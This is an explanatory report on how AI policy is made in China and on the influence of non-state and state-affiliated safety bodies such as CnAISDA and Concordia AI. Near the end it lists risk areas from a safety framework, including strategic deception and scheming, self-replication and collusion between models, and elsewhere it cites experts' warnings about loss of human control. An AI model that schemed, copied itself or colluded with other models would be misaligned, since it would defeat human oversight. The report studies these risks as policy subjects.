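# Civil society and independent AI safety bodies in China: their influence on domestic policy and international norms

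## How AI policy is made in China and what room it leaves for non-state bodies

Party and state organs make AI policy in China, and no outside organisation has a formal vote. Those who try to shape it from outside include scientists, university institutes, standards experts, legal scholars, journalists, litigants and one privately run safety organisation, the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. Some of them also work with foreign scientists and governments on rules for the most capable AI models. Their influence is hard to measure, partly because much of the drafting happens in private and partly because few of them are independent of the state in the way a European or American reader might assume.

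"Civil society" here covers two kinds of organisation. A non-state body is not part of the party, a ministry or a state institution, though it may depend on the state for registration, access or money. A state-affiliated body is a research institute, university centre or association that the state owns, supervises or mainly funds. The distinction is unclear, mostly because of Chinese registration law.

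### The organs that decide

The Communist Party holds the real political power, which it exercises through commissions at the top and party committees inside the ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes almost all of China's AI regulations to lower-level ministries and agencies that need the leadership's approval but work out the requirements themselves.

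The State Council, China's cabinet, issues major plans, such as the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe the cabinet's strategic documents as "wish lists" that leave the concrete measures to ministries. A full statute must go through the National People's Congress, the legislature. The State Council promised a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, but by April 2025 economic troubles had pushed it aside.

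Four agencies matter most below that level:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and the lead author of the binding rules. It doubles as the office of a party commission which Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under it.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them. It does so largely through a research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which in practice also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group.
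- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT appeared, though the leadership never announced this role. Sheehan heard that CnAISDA, the network of institutes that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, sits under it.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the early plans and ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mainly advised the top leadership on science and has had only an indirect part in AI regulation.

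The order in which agencies sign a rule gives some idea of their rank. The interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, were signed by the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator, in that order, according to a list of new rules by the law firm Han Kun (2026). The CAC has kept its lead, at least on binding rules, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought that lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content.

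According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, MIIT and MOST lean towards lighter rules and the CAC towards stricter ones, and their relative influence shifts with the economy and with fear of falling behind the United States. These differences are useful to outsiders, because a proposal that one agency ignores may suit another.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, as in protection from accidents, and security, as in protection from hostile or politically unwelcome acts. This makes it harder to tell what these agencies want. The term covers both the CAC's tests of whether a chatbot will produce forbidden political content ("content *anquan*") and computer scientists' worries about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The ambiguity helps safety researchers because they can raise their concern in terms officials already use. But an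 official call for more AI *anquan* is not by itself evidence that anyone has listened to them.

### From idea to rule

An idea usually starts in expert debate, moves into a think-tank report or commissioned study, then into a technical standard or draft rule, and becomes a binding text after consultation. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, followed two CAC rules back to their origins and found that ideas often move back and forth between these stages. The rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what an app's user sees next, is an example of the full process.

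State media began attacking the news app Toutiao in late 2016 because an algorithm chose its stories, rather than an editor whom the party could hold responsible. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance set up a technical committee, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee held workshops with academics and companies and drafted an industry pledge and technical requirements. By 2020 companies could obtain a certificate based on the requirements. Meanwhile the CAC issued a cruder rule on online content, and in December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of legal work for the next five years. The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms on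 27 August 2021. It and three other agencies signed the final version on 31 December, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2022.

The process took about five years, and a draft was public for four months of that time. An organisation that waits for the public consultation therefore joins the process late.

Outsiders have most to offer in the earlier stages, because the CAC knows a great deal about controlling content but less about machine learning or technical law. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to write passages. Its choice of experts depends partly on which of its bureaus is drafting the regulation and whom that bureau's head already knows. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, other ministries, the public, and then the ministries again.

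Qiao-Franco and van Beek list further channels. Ministries commission research reports from universities and institutes. Scholars write and submit complete draft laws. Prominent people can send recommendations to senior officials in the hope of a *pishi*, a written comment that obliges subordinates to respond. MOST has had its own expert committee on AI governance, with members from CAICT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University. Apart from public consultation, most channels depend on an invitation or a connection, which favours institutions that the state already trusts.

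In China, a document without legal force can turn into an obligation rather quickly, so it is worth trying to influence its wording. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how TC260 published a voluntary framework of AI risks in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

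Qiao-Franco and van Beek hold that technical, economic and social considerations drive AI policy more than ideology does. Sheehan and Singer see control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and labour as supplementary concerns. The history of the algorithm rule fits Sheehan and Singer's view better, since the rule exists because the Party was worried about content, and outsiders influenced what else went into it.

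### What the law allows an organisation to be

People who want to set up an AI safety group in China have to choose a legal form, which determines much of what the group can do. Most non-profit forms require a state department, or an organisation authorised by one, to agree to sponsor and oversee the group as its *supervising unit*.

A **social organisation** is the legal form for membership bodies such as learned societies and industry associations. Under the State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998), the founders need a supervising unit's approval before the civil affairs authorities will register the group. The 1998 text requires at least 50 individual or 30 institutional members. The registrar must also refuse a group if a similar one already exists in the same district and makes another unnecessary, so a second AI safety society in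 a city could fail on that ground alone. The group may not seek profit and must report donations to its supervising unit.

Later versions of the regulations have not loosened the sponsorship rule. The State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2016) kept it. Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations* (2026) reports a further revision, in effect since 17 March 2026, but the changes summarised in LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) concern mergers, liquidation and deregistration. Oversight has become more explicit. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025) sets the annual inspection rules in force since January 2026. Inspectors look at funding sources and changes of leadership, and each group files an account of its party work with its papers.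 The General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council's *关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026), which covers the reform of industry associations, puts the party organisation of an association's supervising unit, if it has one, in charge of the association's party work.

The 1998 regulation contains no article on advocacy, but it forbids a group from acting outside its charter, which the supervising unit vets. A group can therefore give policy advice if its charter provides for it, but it is hard to imagine one campaigning against its supervising unit's own policy.

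A **private non-enterprise unit** suits a research centre or service provider that has no members and is set up with non-state money. The State Council's *Provisional Regulations on the Registration and Management of Civil, Non-Enterprise Institutions* (1998) impose the same sponsorship and donation-reporting requirements, forbid branches, and bar the word "China" from the name. If the supervising unit withdraws its approval, the registrar must cancel the registration, so a centre that embarrasses its sponsor can lose its legal existence even if it has broken no other rule.

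The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of Foundations* require a foundation to have a supervising unit and starting capital of at least 2 million yuan, or 8 million if it raises money from the public nationwide. Serving state employees may not be chair, deputy chair or secretary general, which gives the board a little distance from government. If the original money is Chinese, the legal representative must be a mainland resident. The regulations also cap staff pay and overheads at 10 percent of spending, so a foundation is better suited to making grants than to employing researchers as its main cost.

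Any of these three may also hold charitable status. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' disclosure rules, *慈善组织信息公开办法* (2025), in force since January 2026, require charities to publish their founders, main donors and managers, which helps outsiders find out who funds what.

A company registers with the market regulator and needs no supervising unit. It can sell research or advice, hire whom it likes and put its policy views to officials. It cannot raise charitable donations from the public, and it has to find customers or investors.

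Foreign NGOs, including foundations, think tanks and other non-profits, come under the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2016), usually called the Overseas NGO Law, in force since 1 January 2017. They register with the police rather than the civil affairs authorities. The Ministry of Public Security was also the law's principal drafter, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法*. To operate lawfully, a foreign NGO must either open a representative office with the approval of a Chinese supervising organisation or file for a temporary activity of up to a year with a Chinese partner. Article 16 limits partners to state organs, people's organisations, public institutions and social organisations, which excludes companies. Article 5 bars foreign NGOs from conducting or financing political activities, but the law does not define the term. Foreign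 NGOs also may not raise donations in China.

Article 32 of the same law forbids any organisation or individual on the mainland from taking funding from a foreign NGO that has neither registered nor filed for the activity. A Chinese non-profit can still receive a foreign grant, but only through an account the police know about and for work that is not seen as political. A Chinese company is under the same ban and may be in a more delicate position, because foreign NGOs also may not finance profit-making activities. The law does not cover fees from foreign business clients.

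ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* points out that Article 53 exempts foreign universities and academic organisations that work with Chinese counterparts. This large exemption makes universities the easiest place in China to discuss AI risk with foreigners. The written law is not the only constraint, since the authorities have also suppressed independent NGOs outright.

### Four tests of independence

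Legal form alone does not show how independent an organisation is. Its independence is easier to judge if we also know who registers it, whose consent it needs, who funds it, who appoints its leaders, and whether it can publish findings that the authorities would rather not see.

The table applies them to CAICT, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), and Tencent Research Institute, the technology company's in-house policy think tank. The descriptions of CAICT and I-AIIG draw on *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the AI policy think tank IAPS. The entries on money and appointments are partly inferred from who owns each body.

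| | CAICT | I-AIIG | Tencent Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | State institute inside MIIT | Part of a public university | Part of a company, with no supervising unit |
| Money | The ministry, plus income from testing and certification | The university and outside research funds | Tencent |
| Leaders | The ministry | The university, itself under party leadership | Tencent's management |
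| Unwelcome findings | Unlikely against MIIT policy | Some academic latitude, with unclear limits | Yes, at least where Tencent's interests call for it |

The last row is the most informative and the hardest to fill in, because a body that never publishes an unwelcome finding may have none or may have withheld it. Alarm about AI is not unwelcome in itself. A CAICT report prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over, and I-AIIG's leaders have spoken repeatedly about extreme risks, as IAPS records. TC260's own framework also lists loss of human control as a risk, so both institutes were speaking within a range that the state had accepted.

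In May 2020, when regulators had already singled out deepfakes, Tencent Research Institute published a report that dismissed "deepfake" as an unscientific label for all AI-generated content and warned governments against hasty rules. The disagreement was real, but it also suited Tencent's plans to sell such content, so the institute's independence from the state did not make it disinterested. Companies also have a lot to lose if regulators act against them. In 2018, after the campaign against Toutiao, the CAC had app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks.

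### Levels of influence and the problem of proof

"Influence" can mean at least four things, which don't always occur together. Outsiders may be heard, for instance among the hundred experts the CAC consults. They may shape the wording of official documents, including plans and frameworks without legal force. Less often, they shape a binding rule. They may also change what companies do, with or without a rule. Being heard matters least, but it is the easiest to document because scholars like to mention that they advised a ministry.

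The levels need not come in that order. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. The platform Meituan soon added eight minutes of "flexible" delivery time, well before any regulation. The CAC added provisions on riders' pay, rest and scheduling to its algorithm rule the following year.

A match between an expert's proposal and a later official text is weak evidence that the expert influenced the policy. Scholars and officials read the same foreign material, so two people in Beijing could easily reach the same proposal separately. Early Chinese press coverage of deepfakes, for example, relied heavily on American research. The official decision may also have come before the proposal. A ministry that has decided on a course may commission a report to work out the details, and ambitious scholars write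 towards priorities the leadership has already announced. Sometimes a change originates within the bureaucracy. The final version of the algorithm rule included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices that was not in the draft, most likely because the antitrust regulator had joined as a signatory. And with so many experts making proposals, some will match the final text by chance.

Better evidence of influence exists but is rarer. The best is testimony from people who were present at the discussions, or a document that shows who wrote which passage. The next best is a distinctive feature of the policy that no agency had an obvious reason to want. Timing helps when a phrase is unusual enough to trace to its first appearance, and changes between drafts help when the record shows who commented in between.

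Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article on riders and the outcry over it prompted the provisions on workers. Protecting workers was also far from the CAC's usual work, which supports their account. Strikes by riders had been increasing and the government was in the middle of a wider campaign against the big platforms, so the article may not have been the only cause, but it is hard to explain the provisions without it.

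The case that Tencent influenced China's deepfake rules rests on timing alone. Its May 2020 report proposed "deep synthesis", a term state media had never used, as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but in January 2022 the CAC published draft rules on "deep synthesis". The phrase almost certainly came from Tencent, but outsiders don't know whether it got into the draft through lobbying or because it had become the usual expression by then. The rules also covered far more than face-swapping, including AI-generated text. Tencent's broad definition may have encouraged that wider scope, or the regulators may have planned it already.

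Closed drafting can also lead observers to underestimate advisers' influence. An adviser who rewrote a crucial sentence in a CAC working group may never say so in public, and the published text will name only the agencies that signed it.

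## A network of institutes built to represent China: CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities and research institutes that first appeared in public in Paris in February 2025. Its organisers call it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets standards for the risks of advanced AI. A few well-placed scientists and policy scholars had wanted such a body since late 2023. CnAISDA is much less substantial than the British institute, which was the first of its kind, and it is hard to show that these scientists and scholars have used it to change policy inside China.

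### From Bletchley to Paris

Some Chinese computer scientists have worried about catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry (MOST) published ethical norms which asked that AI always remain under human control. The idea of a dedicated institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain invited China despite fierce opposition. A delegation of academics under Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI scientist, signed a declaration that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

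China's standing at Bletchley was uncertain. Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants in the ministerial meeting on the second day, and Wu was not in the group photograph. According to The Japan Times (2023), however, his ministry announced the next day that he had attended the meeting.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of what followed, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. According to the paper, Bletchley mattered in China mainly because a few well-connected experts saw foreign governments set up bodies to test AI models and wanted a counterpart at home.

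At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to build an international network of safety institutes, but China was not among them. In June, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, several Chinese panellists replying to the MIT professor Max Tegmark were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute.

A month later the party leadership met for its Third Plenum, which sets economic and social goals for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in a passage on public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The decision did not specify which AI risks the system would cover. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which are quite different concerns from loss of control. But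 a senior official from Jiangsu province, writing about the same goal in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Safety advocates could therefore cite the plenum's goal in support of their work, although the decision did not promise them an institute.

Sheehan gives a more practical reason. The Biden administration was preparing to host the international network's first meeting in November 2024, and foreign contacts told the Chinese side that nobody would consider inviting China unless it had an institute. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began to press the government to form one. Sheehan also heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it.

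There was also competition outside the ministries. New institutes appeared in Shanghai and Beijing, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. The most persistent contender was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. He then led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, which opened that September. It works rather like a safety institute for the municipality of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models. Also in September, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

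Those words exactly translate the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted. The match is decent evidence that Zeng helped to shape the project, or at least knew of it five months early. But an anonymous website was already using the same Chinese name by September 2024, so the name may have been in circulation. In any case, Zeng did not secure the institute for Beijing-AISI. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that CnAISDA's member list left out both Beijing-AISI and a similar group in Shanghai, although it included Zeng's other employer, the academy's Institute of Automation.

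The international network met in San Francisco in November with ten members. China was not one of them, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. In early February 2025, CnAISDA appeared on the official list of side events for the Paris AI Action Summit.

CnAISDA launched on 11 February. I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports an audience of more than 150 in person and 140,000 online. Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG, told them that CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with safety institutes around the world.

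CnAISDA also issued a six-point initiative that gave the United Nations the central role in AI governance and safety institutes a supporting one. CnAISDA asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It said the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is stronger language than most governments use, but the initiative was addressed to the world at large and did not bind any Chinese developer.

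### Members, money and name

The eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation and two of MIIT's research institutes, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Unlike the others, CCID has done little on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or argue for development against the members focused on safety.

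IAPS's earlier survey had found that most of these institutes were already doing work similar to that of a foreign AISI before they were grouped under one name, so CnAISDA added little capacity at first. At its launch it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, had many dead links and listed ten experts without giving their roles. Geopolitechs, a Chinese technology policy newsletter whose author had attended side events in Paris, wrote that CnAISDA was "not even a concrete organization" and doubted that it would mean much without an agenda, authority or resources.

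The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development to the audience at home. The Chinese order follows one of Xi Jinping's standing themes, balancing development and *anquan*. The English name also uses "association" where the Chinese uses "research network", possibly to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes that China had hoped to join.

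One explanation for the loose design is that a network spared the government from choosing among institutes with overlapping claims. Another is that it left open the question of who should supervise frontier AI. Geopolitechs interpreted the design as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided, which fits Sheehan's account of rival agencies. But Canada, France and India also assigned the job to groups of existing institutions.

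CnAISDA differs more sharply from the UK institute, which started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. The UK institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack, and researches how developers might show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also deals with its foreign counterparts, which is the only one of these jobs that CnAISDA took on. Some CnAISDA members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, do test models, but they did so before joining and do it under their own names.

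### Four people and their access

Whatever weight CnAISDA has comes mostly from a few individuals, three of them at Tsinghua.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He runs Tsinghua's College of AI and an undergraduate programme that has trained many of the founders and researchers of China's AI companies. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. Yao is also one of the bluntest people in China about the dangers of AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed event held in Shanghai each July, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and added, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

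Xue Lan has the closest links to domestic policy. He advises the State Council from outside, and he chaired the MOST committee that wrote the 2021 norms on human control. He was also the lead drafter of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. CnAISDA's website did not mention her at launch, but she acted as its main public advocate. In an article for the *South China Morning Post*, she wrote that CnAISDA had government support and asked the major AI powers to keep a separate channel for work on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing very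 capable models openly could be catastrophic. Fu answered that openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument is respectable, and it also suits China's AI companies, many of which release their models openly.

Zeng Yi belongs to the MOST committee that Xue chaired. He has also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council, where he spoke of a risk of human extinction. His access is wide but more international than the others', which may help explain why his institute is outside the network.

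All four had this access before CnAISDA existed. This makes it difficult to credit the association with anything they achieve.

### Influence, or a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues regard the founding of CnAISDA as a victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risk, and they think the group's ideas may since have reached the top leadership. Their best evidence is an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leading body. It was only the second such session on AI. The official readout referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". CnAISDA had asked for early-warning thresholds in its Paris initiative about two months earlier.

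China was calling for safeguards against AI risks before CnAISDA existed. In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and for an assurance that AI would not slip beyond human control. MIRI, an American institute that works on extinction risk from AI, quotes the speech in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

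The expert who briefed the Politburo, former Xi'an Jiaotong University president Zheng Nanning, did not come from CnAISDA's membership either. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly on frontier safety before that summer. Yao or Xue may still have reached the people who wrote the readout, since officials have listened to both for years. But in that case the influence was their own, and CnAISDA contributed little to it.

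Singer and colleagues think it more likely that the government backed CnAISDA simply because it wanted to take part in international talks. Most of CnAISDA's design fits this explanation. It had an English website, was launched abroad, and had no domestic duties. Sheehan's account of the invitation also supports this explanation, as do the notes from Paris in Geopolitechs, which report that the Chinese delegation saw the network of institutes as a Western attempt to decide how the world tests AI models while keeping China out.

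The two explanations are partly compatible. The experts seem to have wanted an institute for the sake of safety, and the government seems to have wanted a seat in international discussions, so the experts could get their institute by presenting it as a way to gain that seat. Policy entrepreneurs, who use expertise and connections to put ideas on the government's agenda, fairly commonly succeed this way. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If the government wanted only a seat, it had no reason to give CnAISDA staff or powers once the institute was running. If the leadership had come to share the experts' view, it would eventually give someone the job of testing Chinese frontier models, though not necessarily CnAISDA.

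### The July 2025 test

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues named the upcoming WAIC as an early test of how seriously top leaders would treat frontier safety and of whether concrete commitments would follow.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had dealt explicitly with AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, said on stage that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI, whose staff attended the conference, believes no official had confirmed this in public before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CnAISDA also reissued a slightly expanded set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies.

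The leadership's part was less impressive. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humans should always control AI, but the published summary of his speech differed little from what he had said the year before. A Global AI Governance Action Plan proposed risk testing, emergency response and shared platforms for safety tests, but it was issued in the conference's name, and no ministry took responsibility for carrying it out. The opening ceremony also introduced another new body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, to build capacity and coordinate policy, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Its role overlaps with CnAISDA's, which does not suggest that officials had chosen CnAISDA as their sole representative abroad.

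The association therefore gained public visibility and official recognition, but the state made no new binding commitment on frontier models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest reached a similar conclusion that October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). They found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and that it had taken "little substantive action" on global risks. Many people had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to lead to a body that tested models, but they wrote that China had so far built something closer to a platform for engagement.

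### What it has done since

CnAISDA has continued mainly to host and attend meetings. In March 2026, its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign group. The forum presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks and on how to verify that countries keep them, according to I-AIIG (2026).

At the July 2026 WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented his team's work on automated safety testing and named three dangers: misuse, loss of control in long-running tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an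 organisation's safety practices are. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have.

In its account of the event, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), I-AIIG promised further work on testing and standards and more exchanges with foreign institutes. It did not report any joint tests with them, or that CnAISDA had been admitted to the international network.

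The move from a public plenary in 2025 to a private evening event in 2026 could have several explanations. Technical discussion with foreigners may go better in private. There was also more competition for attention in 2026, because Xi gave the keynote and China had just founded WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation.

Conditions abroad had also worsened for a body meant to talk to other safety institutes. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, one of the eight members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with it and makes American researchers wary of contact. Three months later it renamed its own institute, dropping the word "safety". Governments have meanwhile talked to each other directly. China and Britain, for instance, held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported.

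Xi's speech at the 2026 conference is the best new evidence for the view that safety experts are being heard. He asked for measures against loss of control and for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", wording close to that of the Politburo session. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing about the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), knew of no earlier case of Xi referring specifically to loss of control of AI. She also cautioned that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy and that the leadership may not share the concerns of foreign safety researchers. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered an explanation that does not depend on CnAISDA, which is that Chinese models have come close to the best American ones and a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it takes other countries'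 fears seriously.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat differing accounts of how AI safety is viewed below the top leadership. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information, and he thought proposals about loss of control would interest them little. Paul Triolo saw an important change since 2025. He argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because the government is building a system in which the Shanghai laboratory develops the technical tools for testing while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. His examples from Beijing include I-AIIG and Zeng's Beijing-AISI. Beijing-AISI seems to have done rather well despite being left out of CnAISDA, and has produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to catastrophic and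 existential risks.

Triolo's argument fairly corrects the expectation that China will copy Britain, but a system of this kind still needs a body with the authority to make companies hand over their models. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has that authority, and the laboratory builds models that compete with those it would be judging. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a guide to the agencies behind the planned talks with Washington published in mid-2026, lists CnAISDA among many Chinese bodies with a stake in the matter and concludes that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. When official attention to loss of control increased in September 2026, Concordia AI traced the increase to the CAC and TC260, neither of which is a member of CnAISDA.

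As of late 2026, Beijing's desire for a seat in international discussions explains CnAISDA itself better than the experts' influence does. The leadership's language has moved closer to the experts' concerns, but the association is not known to have gained any power as a result.

### How independent it is

CnAISDA's legal status is unclear. Sheehan notes that it is not formally part of the government, although it reportedly sits under the NDRC. The trade publication MLex calls it "semi-governmental". It names only eight institutions, too few to register as a social organisation, so it may have no separate registration. This would help explain why it has no staff or accounts of its own.

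CnAISDA has no known income apart from contributions by its members, nearly all of which depend on ministries, public universities or government-backed laboratories. It had no named director at its launch. The people who speak for it are appointed to their posts by their own institutions, where the party has a say in senior appointments. University presidents, for example, are generally party officials. By these measures CnAISDA is a state-affiliated body, although its most prominent members held their views on AI risk long before the state took an interest in them.

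CnAISDA has published hardly any findings of its own, so there is little evidence of whether it would publish unwelcome ones. Its experts can say alarming things about AI in general. Yao did so at a state-backed conference, and in April 2026 Zeng said on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. A harder test would be for CnAISDA to report under its own name that a leading Chinese model is dangerous, or that the CAC's rules overlook the main risks. It has not done so, and without testers or a budget it would have trouble producing such a report even if the NDRC did not object.

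## A privately run safety organisation: Concordia AI

Concordia AI tests AI models for catastrophic risks, writes safety guidance with Chinese developers and explains Chinese AI policy to foreigners. It is the closest thing China has to an independent technical safety body. Unlike CnAISDA, it regularly publishes its own findings, including tests in which Chinese models did worse than the leading American ones. Its effect on official policy is hard to establish, partly because most accounts of its work with government come from Concordia itself.

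### Founder, legal form and money

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, started in AI about ten years ago at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up. In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said the next steps were a move to Britain to study how the world had governed earlier dual-use technologies, and consulting for OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, Tse helped BAAI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia around that time. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, also lists work as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan and an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that began at Oxford.

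Concordia calls itself an "independent social enterprise", which is not a form in which non-profits can register under Chinese law. Other descriptions are no more precise: the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a "startup". Concordia is most probably a company. If so, it does not need a ministry's consent to exist, but its money has to come from clients or investors instead of public donations.

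None of these accounts gives Concordia AI's headcount, its income, a list of its funders and clients, or a policy on which funding it will refuse. Its newsletter and reports from 2026 name at least eight people, so it is more than a one-person organisation but probably not large.

The gap matters most for funding. Concordia advises AI companies and also scores AI models. Without knowing which companies pay it, if any, readers cannot judge whether its advisory work affects the scores. There is no sign that Concordia has softened a result for a client. Foreign funding would raise a different problem, because Chinese officials might discount what Concordia tells them.

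Its leadership looks independent of the state. Tse founded the organisation and still runs it, and there is no indication that a ministry chose any of its managers. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, has an academic background. *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile by the Oxford research group AIGI, mentions earlier work with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations at Peking University.

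### A framework for deciding when to stop

In July 2025 Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They have since issued version 2.0. The framework is voluntary guidance for developers deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing.

A developer that follows the framework works through six stages. It identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, tests the model against those thresholds, and uses the results to judge the overall risk. It then acts to reduce the risk and makes particular people inside the company responsible for the whole process.

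The risks fall into four families: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks to society at large. For the tests that accompanied the first version, the researchers narrowed these down to seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a model carries out by itself and without control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself
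- collusion between models

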